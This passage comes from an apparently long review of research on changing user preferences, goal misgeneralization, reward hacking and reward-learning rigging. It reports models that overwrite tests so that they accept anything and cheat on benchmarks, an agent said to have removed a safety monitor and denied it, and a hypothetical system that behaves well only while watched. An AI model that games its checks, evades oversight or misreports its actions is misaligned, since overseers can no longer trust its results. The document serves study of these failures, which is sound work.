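If the two labellers disagree about every pair and the change comes at step 81, 80% of the labels reflect the old preference, and ordinary DPO learns that preference. Non-Stationary DPO stayed above 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, in all these conditions. When the change was strong and late, it was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary methods. When the labellers disagreed about 70% of the pairs or fewer, the methods were about equally accurate.

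Another experiment used survey questions about global issues. The labels moved gradually from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and the researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 points. Non-Stationary DPO scored above 60%, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored dates. Adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO made no meaningful difference, so the dates alone were not enough for this model to learn to give recent answers more weight.

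In a third dataset, the labels first favoured helpfulness and later favoured safety. Non-Stationary DPO led by more than 10 points when this change was gradual. For sudden changes, the researchers set γ to 1 − ln(100)/(100 − *c*), where *c* is the time step at which the preferences changed. This gives every comparison from before the change less than 1% of the newest comparison's weight. But a developer who knew when the preferences changed could delete the older comparisons instead. The results with γ = 0.95 are more informative about ordinary use, because that setting didn't depend on the time of the change.

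The two methods performed equally well when the labels never changed, so discounting did not appear to reduce performance. The filter example suggests that it should, at least somewhat. But with γ = 0.95, 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps still carry about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted ones, which may have been plenty for this task. A developer with a few hundred comparisons might see performance drop.

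The researchers in these experiments simulated drift by replacing one reward model with another, or one country's answers with another's, so no one's preferences actually changed. Real changes are probably smaller and less tidy. They may affect only some topics, and people may start asking different questions at the same time. The experiments show that recency weighting can recover a new standard when it has replaced an old one, but they didn't measure how often such replacements occur in real feedback.

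### Recent changes that a developer might not want to follow

Non-Stationary DPO uses the date of each comparison but has no information about why the answers changed, so it follows every recent change. In the experiment with helpfulness and safety, the newer labels happened to favour safety. If the order had been reversed, the same weighting would have pushed the model towards helping with dangerous requests.

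Son and colleagues list new information, social influence and changes in who is answering as causes of drift. These causes seem to call for different responses. If people have learned that a medicine is unsafe, their older ratings of advice about it are out of date. If a company starts recruiting raters in another country, the labels may change even though no individual's preferences have. And if a model has flattered its users, their recent ratings may partly reflect the flattery. A developer could exempt some comparisons, such as those about safety, from discounting, but would have to decide which ones.

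Training also produces a fixed model. Son and colleagues acknowledge that future users will interact with a model aligned to their past preferences. In the filter example, uncertainty about the traveller rises from 2 to 8 after six months without a new reading. Frequent retraining would limit this for a whole population, but it is a clumsy way to follow one person's changing preferences.

### Reward models that read examples

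*Adaptive Alignment* (Harland, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) proposes switching between policies instead of retraining. A system would learn many policies in advance, each suited to a different balance of objectives, and start with the one that seems most likely to fit the user. It would then watch for reactions such as facial expressions and move to a neighbouring policy when the user seemed unhappy. Unlike the weights in Dynamic Preference Inference, these adjustments would depend on evidence from a person. The paper includes no experiments, and Harland and colleagues point out that the system could adjust only after doing something the user dislikes.

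In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a reward model that takes example comparisons in its prompt as evidence of preferences before it evaluates a new pair of replies. Changing the examples changes the evaluation, while the model's parameters stay the same.

For each reply, the model produces a utility score and an evidence score. The difference between the utilities gives the standard Bradley-Terry probability that the user prefers the first reply to the second. The evidence scores determine the level of confidence in that probability. The probability and confidence together define a beta distribution, a curve over all probabilities from 0 to 1. A flat curve means there is no information about which reply the user would prefer, and a narrow peak at 0.9 means there is high confidence that the user would choose the first reply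 nine times in ten.

During training, a penalty pulls this curve towards the flat one. The penalty is proportional to λ/N, where N is the number of examples and λ is a constant, so it weakens as examples accumulate. If a comparison always has the same label, Hong and colleagues prove that the ideal prediction is

(1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ = 0.1, the probability is 92% for one example and 99.4% for sixteen. Without the penalty, training would keep pushing it towards 100%. When the researchers tested how closely the model's choices tracked the mix of preferences in 32 examples, removing the penalty raised the average error from 10 to 25 percentage points.

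On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two replies, accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. An ordinary fixed reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, so for standard preferences a user would have to supply dozens of comparisons just to match it.

The advantage appears when someone's preferences are unusual. In tests of helpfulness and safety, the researchers reversed the labels in the examples so that the worse reply was marked as preferred. The model followed the reversed preference up to 89% of the time, even when this meant choosing more harmful or dishonest replies. A fixed reward model can't adapt like this. But this flexibility also lets whoever writes the examples decide what counts as a good reply, so a developer would need some limits that the examples cannot change.

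Hong and colleagues also reversed only some of the examples, then measured how often the model followed the reversed preference on new moral dilemmas. Ideally, if 30% of the examples were reversed, the model would follow the reversed preference 30% of the time. The average gap from this ideal was 9.9 percentage points with eight examples and 7.6 points with 64, smaller than the gap for a language model acting as a judge.

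This target is sensible when the examples come from a group that disagrees, but wrong for a person who has changed their mind, because it blends their old preference with their new one. The method uses undated examples and treats them all as reflecting one shared standard. A system that used it for someone whose preferences change would need to choose which examples to show, and discounting or deleting old ones would raise the same difficulties as in retraining.

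### Asking a user with no history

Sometimes an assistant has no examples because the user is new or has turned off its memory. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by turning existing benchmarks into conversations. Each question comes with a simulated user who cares about a few aspects of the answer, and those aspects depend on the context. A beginner and an expert may need different explanations even when the correct answer is the same. The model has to identify what information about the user is missing, ask useful questions and adapt its reasoning. The benchmark then uses a detailed scoring guide to measure how well the reply fits the user.

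Li and colleagues tested 21 models on 10 tasks. In 29.0% of cases, naive attempts to personalise produced a reply that fitted the user's preferences worse than a generic one. An assistant can therefore give worse replies by acting on a poor estimate of what someone wants. Similarly, in the filter example, a very noisy reading should move the estimate only a little. Most attempts to personalise did not make the fit worse, and the generic replies also failed to meet individual needs, so the result doesn't support treating everyone alike.

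The simulated users in PrefDisco have preferences that vary with the situation, but the model has no history with them to draw on. A long history helps by providing more evidence, but it also makes the task harder because some of that evidence is out of date.

### Histories in which preferences change

Several recent benchmarks give a model a long record of conversations and test whether it can track changes in the user. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which has 20 simulated people and more than 180 interaction histories. Events in these people's lives change their traits and preferences. The roughly 6,000 test queries cover seven skills, including recognising the latest preference the user has expressed.

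In tests reported in *RGMem* (2025), a language model without a special memory system answered 51.86% of the PersonaMem queries correctly. The paper's proposed memory system raised the score by more than 22 points, to about 74%. It condenses a history into several levels of summary and changes the broader summaries only when enough evidence has built up. Current models may well do better than these 2025 scores, but the difference suggests that organising the evidence matters as well as having it.

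Later benchmarks give models less direct evidence of users' preferences. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) simulates more than 1,000 users, and models must mostly infer preferences from the tasks users bring rather than from explicit statements. In *PERMA* (2026), preferences develop through more than 800 events spread over many sessions, and the wording of requests includes the kind of noise found in real prompts. *EvoArena* (2026) includes a test in which a user's preferences change in several steps. The model has to infer them from choices, constraints and repeated requests, then apply them to a decision that isn't in the history.

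*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) uses real, timestamped records that average about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per user. It separates lasting preferences from short-term ones, such as an interest in a city that ends with the trip. It treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change in preference.

That rule would correctly ignore the traveller's one fast flight to a funeral. It works less well for someone who becomes a parent and says so once, because one event can change many preferences. A benchmark whose answer key depends on repetition may mark a quick, correct update as a mistake. Real records avoid the artificial changes in the earlier benchmarks, but they don't show what a person wanted, so the designers still have to decide what counts as a change.

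Even when a system finds the newest information, it may not use it. Turowski (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, studied this with updated facts rather than preferences. Each model received four statements, including the current version of the fact. Replacing one unrelated statement with an obsolete version of the fact reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 100% to 44.6%. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a larger and newer model, fell to 87.8%. All 50 of the new errors that Turowski classified repeated the obsolete version.

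Giving a model more context can make it less accurate. When Turowski allowed the smaller model 512 tokens of retrieved text instead of 64, its accuracy dropped from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the newest statement. Preferences are probably even harder to handle than facts, because an old preference, unlike an outdated fact, may still hold in some situations.

An outdated memory can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that kept adding entries to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Similarly, if a traveller who made ten cheap bookings now cares more about saving time, an assistant that remembers those bookings could serve them worse than one that starts by asking.

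### What developers tell their models to do

Developers have begun to publish rules for some of these cases. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want.

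According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should not treat a request made in one context as a standing preference unless the user says it is one. The model should keep what the user said apart from what it has inferred, and weigh the benefit of using old information against the risk that it is stale. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check first if the bank details have changed.

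These rules work well in the funeral example. One fast flight would not change the assistant's plans for the holiday, and a traveller who said "always book the fastest flight from now on" would get what they asked for. A traveller who has slowly come to value time, but has never mentioned it, is harder to serve. The assistant could notice the pattern and ask about it, but it should not, without asking, change a standing instruction to buy the cheapest ticket. That seems right for a purchase, since asking takes little time. Asking about each of the many small choices in a conversation would be tiresome, so there the model has to rely on its inference.

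What someone wants now can also conflict with what they would want after some thought. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new passage on this, which warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, aims for immediate approval, or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its own forecast as "a decision the user has already made".

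In effect, the Spec lets a prediction about someone's future preferences justify a question or a warning, but not an action on their behalf. This protects people from a model that has misjudged them. It also means that if a user ignores the warning, the model sends the email even if its prediction was right.

Mowshowitz thinks many of the Spec's new examples are too easy to help much with difficult cases, because several considerations point to the same answer. He contrasts the Spec's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. That approach presumably relies more on the model's judgement to balance present and longer-term wishes.

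Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the new version came out, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

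## Agents that score well without pursuing the goal

A developer can reward a model only for doing the right thing and still end up with one that pursues something else. The reward depends only on how the model behaves in the situations that come up during training. If two goals call for the same actions in all of those situations, a model that has learned either goal earns full reward, and the developer can't tell from the reward which goal it learned.

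*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a user, Alice. Her reward for a flight is −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 if it flies at night. The assistant sees her choose twice, and both times she takes the only non-stop flight. It searches for weights that explain her choices and happens to find +1, −5 and +2, as though she liked expensive night flights. The table shows her first choice, then an invented choice between two non-stop flights.

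| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Alice's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, taken | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First choice, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First choice, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New choice | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| New choice | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both reward functions rank the flight that Alice took highest, but they differ on the new choice, where the assistant books the expensive night flight. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it. A shift can expose the difference, but the objective was already wrong beforehand.

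### What counts as goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) say that an agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as though it were optimising some other reward. To make the last condition precise, they calculate how probable the agent's path is under two models. The first is a mixture of goal-seeking agents, each with its own reward function, and the second is a mixture of "devices", which react to whatever is in front of them by a fixed rule. An agent with low reward counts as a case of goal misgeneralization if its path fits the first model better. In a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, but only 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised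 route.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as capable if a little further tuning would make it perform well. This condition excludes agents that have stopped working.

The reward used in training also helps to separate this failure from a badly specified reward:

| Failure | Behaviour in the new situation | Score there on the training reward |
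|---|---|---|
| Badly specified reward | Competent | High, though the result is bad |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competent | Low |
| Incompetence | Aimless or stuck | Low |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's incomplete proxies belong in the first row, because their robot does exactly what its objective rewards. In practice, it can be hard to tell which row a case belongs in. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training included few harmful requests and it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers.

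### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

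An agent that ignores coins will run into some by accident. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they also made the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed. In the original experiment, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so the coin may have influenced its behavior somewhat.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In the replication, placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough. A similar experiment with a mouse and cheese needed more variety. The mouse learned to head for the top right corner of a maze, and it kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

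The agent's exact proxy was harder to identify. It might have been moving right or looking for the wall at the end, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, which predicts future reward, valued positions just before the wall most highly, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies. In Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), the critic helps to choose the preference weights, so those weights may be a poor guide to what the policy is pursuing.

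A proxy can also be a useful step towards the goal. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest requires a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test mazes, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still routinely gathered all of them before opening the last chests. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

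### Following a partner and cutting down the forest

The CoinRun agent had stopped learning by the time the coin moved. Two cases in Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent that responds to current evidence may not do better.

In one example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after it left. This adaptation is fairly sophisticated, since the agent works out what to do afresh each episode.

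The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always went in a wrong order. The agent could observe its own rewards, so it had the evidence it needed to stop following the bot. It kept following, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Training had never rewarded following itself, but it did include an exercise in predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner a particularly strong cue.

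Language models have a similar weakness. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated stock-trading business with a set objective. Recent models that otherwise kept to the objective often drifted from it when the researchers started them off with a record of a weaker agent's actions. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift.

In the other case, the agent learns continually, with no separate test phase. It earns a point for each tree it chops on a 10×10 grid. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best policy is therefore to leave most trees standing.

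At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. By the time it was good at chopping, it had cleared the forest in most copies of the environment. It then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never came back.

One could argue either that this agent had the wrong goal or that it just hadn't learned how forests work. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum between chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. Either way, the feedback was correct throughout and the agent never stopped updating. Its own actions caused the shift, and the evidence that would have corrected the agent arrived after the damage.

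Asking the user questions also doesn't prove that a system is trying to serve them. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values, in which the model asked for each value before answering. Gopher then asked the right questions when a problem had one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. An assistant that checks with the user before every booking could have learned the same habit.

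### Training on the cases that separate goal from proxy

If a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in one corner, ordinary training does little to correct a mouse that just goes to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then scores, on average, at most 0.01 below the best possible. Training that stops anywhere within that margin can produce this mouse, which may score 0 in a world where the cheese is never in the corner. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it is likely.

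The proposed remedy, minimax-regret training, changes what training minimises. An adversary (another part of the training program) looks for the mazes with the highest regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the agent learns to do well on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and the average loss can rise from 0.01 to 1. By a second theorem, if training gets within 0.01 of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, the agent will be within 0.01 of optimal on any mixture of the mazes available to the adversary.

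The experiments used three grid tasks, including a version of keys and chests, and varied the share of mazes that separate the goal from the proxy. For ordinary training to succeed, such mazes had to make up about 10% of the total in two tasks and about 1% in the third. In the task with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded with a 1% share. The strongest combination could edit mazes and had access to the best possible score for each one. It worked in all three tasks at every share above zero that was tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

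The best possible score is seldom known in real training, so the practical version uses the best score the agent has achieved on that maze. If the agent has always made the same mistake there, its best score equals its current score, so its estimated regret is zero and the adversary moves on to other mazes. This seems to be roughly why the maze-editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests.

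Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes. This is easy to arrange when the goal is to reach a piece of cheese. For a travel assistant, someone would have to construct the unusual trips and know what the traveller would want on each one, which is what the assistant is supposed to learn.

### Language models that learn the answer key

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran an experiment similar to CoinRun on language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, always with the correct answer as option A. Every reward was accurate. On new questions with the answers shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right, compared with 82% after training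 on shuffled answers.

The models could sometimes still do the mathematics when they answered wrongly. In one example, a model correctly worked out that one drink cost $2 more than another, then chose option A, which was 3. According to an AI judge, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong one in 66% of cases. A stricter check of only the final number in the reasoning put this at 19%. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so a confounded reward does not always produce the shortcut.

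Models can also exploit an error in the grader. This is a case of badly specified rewards, since the grader rewards the wrong behaviour, but here too a rising score may not be evidence of progress.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model passed a test separately from whether it solved the problem. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and it could edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test. The training reward depended on whether the test passed. The researchers also checked the arithmetic against the original problem but never used that result in training. Of eight models trained directly in this way, two learned to cheat.

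The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before the same training. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but 1.2% of these were cheats. Qwen2.5-7B went on to cheat in 96% of its final answers, almost always by replacing the test with one that accepts anything. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly cheated. In the models where cheating became common, further training raised the reward, which was a proxy for the goal, while the ability to solve the actual problem stalled or declined.

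In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule for which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". A weak grader that checked only the trains in the question would also accept a list of the eastbound trains by name. The researchers detected such lists by renaming the trains, since only a real rule still works under new names. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

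They also trained two copies of one model that differed only in the grader. The copy with the weak grader earned more and more reward for answers that failed when the trains were renamed. With a grader that renamed the trains, the reward for such answers stayed near zero. This is better evidence about the cause than the comparison between commercial models, which differ in many other ways.

### How often current models exploit their tests

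*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tests that contradict the written instructions, so any model that passes must have cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of short programming problems with the same kind of altered test.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated. On another version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt, but only 1% of the time with instructions to stop and report flawed tests. On the larger projects, an option to hand the task to a human lowered its cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 could evidently follow the instructions, and its behavior depended on which cues the prompt made prominent, so it seems too simple to say that it had one fixed goal of passing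 tests.

Models continued to cheat on tests in 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR also estimates the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human would need. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports estimates for this model ranging from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model in one analysis of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

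Teaching a model good character first may not prevent this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave models character training before training them on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and they still learned to exploit the tests. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its models had been copying solutions from the project's version history and from spare copies of the code, so the developers removed those files and protected the tests.

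However, a faulty grader doesn't always do much harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 programming tasks using either the original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about 105 per task. The original tests accepted many wrong programs. In one model family, nearly half of the answers that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones contained real errors. Yet after 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than those trained on the stricter set. The share of wrongly rewarded answers did not grow during training, and the untrained models had already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training probably selected existing errors rather than teaching the models to exploit the tests. The models were small, trained only briefly, and could not edit the tests, so the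 result is compatible with the heavy cheating in *Countdown-Code*.

### When new reward data repairs the objective

New reward data can correct a wrong objective only if it includes situations where the goal and the proxy lead to different rewards. Training the CoinRun agent on a thousand more levels with the coin at the end would make it better at jumping over obstacles, but it would still head for the end of the level when the coin is elsewhere.

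In the Maze task used to evaluate DPI, the goal is always in the same corner. An agent that learned to go to that corner would do as well as one that learned to reach the goal, so we can't tell from DPI's 59% success rate which behavior the agent learned.

Data that does separate the two may still fix only part of the problem. Mishra and colleagues gave their biased models 200 more training steps with the answers shuffled. Many recovered on mathematics, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A for about 84% of questions on other subjects. Before this extra training, when asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it honestly, this model chose killing 84% of the time when it was option A and never when it was option B. Afterward, it still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. These tests used only 50 questions on other subjects and one about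 earning money, but a developer who checked only mathematics could have missed the problem.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) offer an explanation of why old goals survive retraining. They trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them on a different object. They then tested 108 agents on every pairing of 24 objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and values from the first stage persisted even when the second stage did not reward them.

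Their model treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its features together until the object is worth some target amount, then stops. In a simplified version with a target of 4, where colour and shape are equally easy to learn, the values develop like this:

| After training on | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 |
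| Then black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When the second stage begins, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape, so the values of black and cross need to rise by only 1 each. Nothing lowers the value of red. The retrained agent will go for black crosses every time the trainers check, but if it is offered a red diamond and a black diamond, it will tend to choose the red one. If the second stage had included red objects that earned nothing and got in the way, training would have tended to lower the value of red.

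These are small agents trained in simple mazes in one or two stages. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well, so the order usually made little difference. However, the example shows how retraining on a person's new preference could succeed by every measure the developer uses but still leave the old preference in place.

### A test for goal tracking

To find out whether an updating agent follows the goal, a researcher has to make the goal and a plausible proxy recommend different actions. For the Maze task, the test could work as follows:

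1. Before training, write down the intended goal and the suspected proxy, here "reach the goal" and "go to the corner".
2. Train the agent as usual, then move the goal to another place partway through an episode, where the agent can see it. Don't use these episodes for training.
3. Count how often the agent reaches the goal and how often it reaches the old corner. Don't use its training reward or how well its weights match its returns.
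4. Repeat the test with the goal invisible, to measure how often the agent reaches it by accident.
5. Train another agent with the goal in varied places, to check that the task is possible.

An agent that reaches the new position in 60 of 100 episodes, compared with 5 when the goal is invisible, is tracking the goal. One that goes to the old corner 60 times has learned the proxy, and one that reaches neither may just be unable to navigate. If the agent keeps learning after the shift, the researcher should also record how much it loses before it recovers, since the tree-chopping agent recovered only after the forest was gone.

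The funeral is a natural test for the travel assistant. Suppose the cheapest flight arrived in time on every earlier trip, so looking only for the cheapest flight led to the same bookings as trying to get the traveller there in time at a reasonable price. This time, the cheapest flight would land a day too late. The test should measure whether the traveller arrives in time at a reasonable price. If the assistant was trained on approval ratings, a high rating at the time of booking doesn't count, because the traveller may not yet have noticed the date.

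The holiday that follows tests whether the assistant understood why the traveller took the fast flight. An assistant that has learned to copy the latest booking will choose the fast flight again, while one that understood the deadline will go back to the cheap one. If the traveller's priorities have changed in the meantime, the researcher needs new evidence of what the traveller wants. Without it, the researcher will mark a correct update as a failure.

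Passing a test rules out only the proxies that would have led to different behaviour from the goal in that test. Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent wasn't pursuing it, but a further test with a permeable wall was needed to tell whether the agent was moving right or looking for the wall. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system that knows its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves, and so behaves well while they are watching. Such a system would pass any test it could recognise as a test, which is one reason the researchers recommend examining a model's internal computation as well as its actions.

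## When the agent can steer what it learns

The CoinRun agent could not affect where its trainers put the coin, but an assistant that learns from a person while serving them can change the evidence it receives by what it says and does. Suppose the travel assistant doesn't know whether a new client is price-minded or time-minded, and will treat the client's next answer as final. Cheap flights are easy to find, so it expects to score 10 with a price-minded client and 4 with a time-minded one. If a neutral question gets the answer "price" 60% of the time, asking it is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. If "Shall I save you some money?" gets that answer 90% of the time, asking it is worth 9.4, so an assistant that maximises its score will ask the leading question.

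Steering its own learning in this way is called rigging, and Dynamic Preference Inference has a mild form of it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when a learning process allows rigging. Their agent learns its reward function while optimising for it.

### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Let *h* be a complete history of what the agent does and observes. A reward-learning process, ρ, assigns probabilities to the candidate reward functions given each history, P(R | *h*, ρ). The agent's policy π affects the history, so it may also affect which reward function the process learns.

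A process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities:

Σₕ P(*h* | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | *h*, ρ) R is the same for every π

Here ξ is the agent's prior, its starting probabilities for the environments it might be in. The condition must hold from every later point as well as from the start. The travel assistant fails it, because price gets 60% of the weight in the average after a neutral question and 90% after a leading one. Like someone learning about a fixed taste under Pramanik's martingale condition, an agent with an unriggable learning process can expect to learn something, but it can't choose an action that shifts the average in a direction it prefers.

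The stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. The reward function must then depend only on the environment, μ, and the history can serve only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. In symbols, there must be some rule η, linking environments to reward functions, for which

P(R | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | *h*, ξ)

The last factor is ordinary Bayesian learning about the world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are not uninfluenceable.

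### A child choosing a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as settling which career to value. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor reward function pays 1. The learning rule never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents:

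| The child's prior | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Yes | Yes |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Yes | No |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | No | No |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. The child expects an average reward of 5.5 and has no reason to prefer asking one parent over the other.

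If all four combinations are equally likely, both parents still have a 50% chance of saying "banker", so the child can't shift the expected reward function. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain of the banker reward, and asking the father makes the child certain of the doctor reward. η would have to give the banker reward a probability of both 1 and 0 in this world, which is impossible, so the choice of parent helps to determine the objective.

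A child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as an objective. If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the objective by choosing which parent to ask. Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing from her answer.

### An objective that the agent can reverse

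Even an unriggable process can go badly wrong. In another example, a fair coin decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. If it plays white, it gets a reward of 1 when white wins, and if it plays black, it gets 1 when black wins. But before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

The agent has the "white wins" objective after heads without the swap and after tails with it, so the probability is 1/2 either way. The expected reward function is the same, so the process is unriggable. But with the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. If it wins half its games when it tries and can lose almost all of them on purpose, the swap raises its expected score from 0.5 to nearly 1. The unriggable condition doesn't rule out the swap because it depends only on the average over objectives, not on which side the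 agent is playing when it has each one.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for observations and the same expected reward function after every complete history. The agent's best policy is therefore the same under both processes.

That makes the theorem less reassuring than it may sound. The chess example can be redescribed with a hidden fact, fixed from the start, about whether white or black ought to win. If white ought to win, the coin lands heads without the swap and tails with it, and if black ought to win, the results are reversed. The coin still looks fair to the agent, and its objective now depends only on a fact it can't change. But the agent chooses its side, and it still chooses the one that is supposed to lose. Being uninfluenceable protects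 people only if the designers have made the objective depend on the right facts.

### Accepting a certain loss

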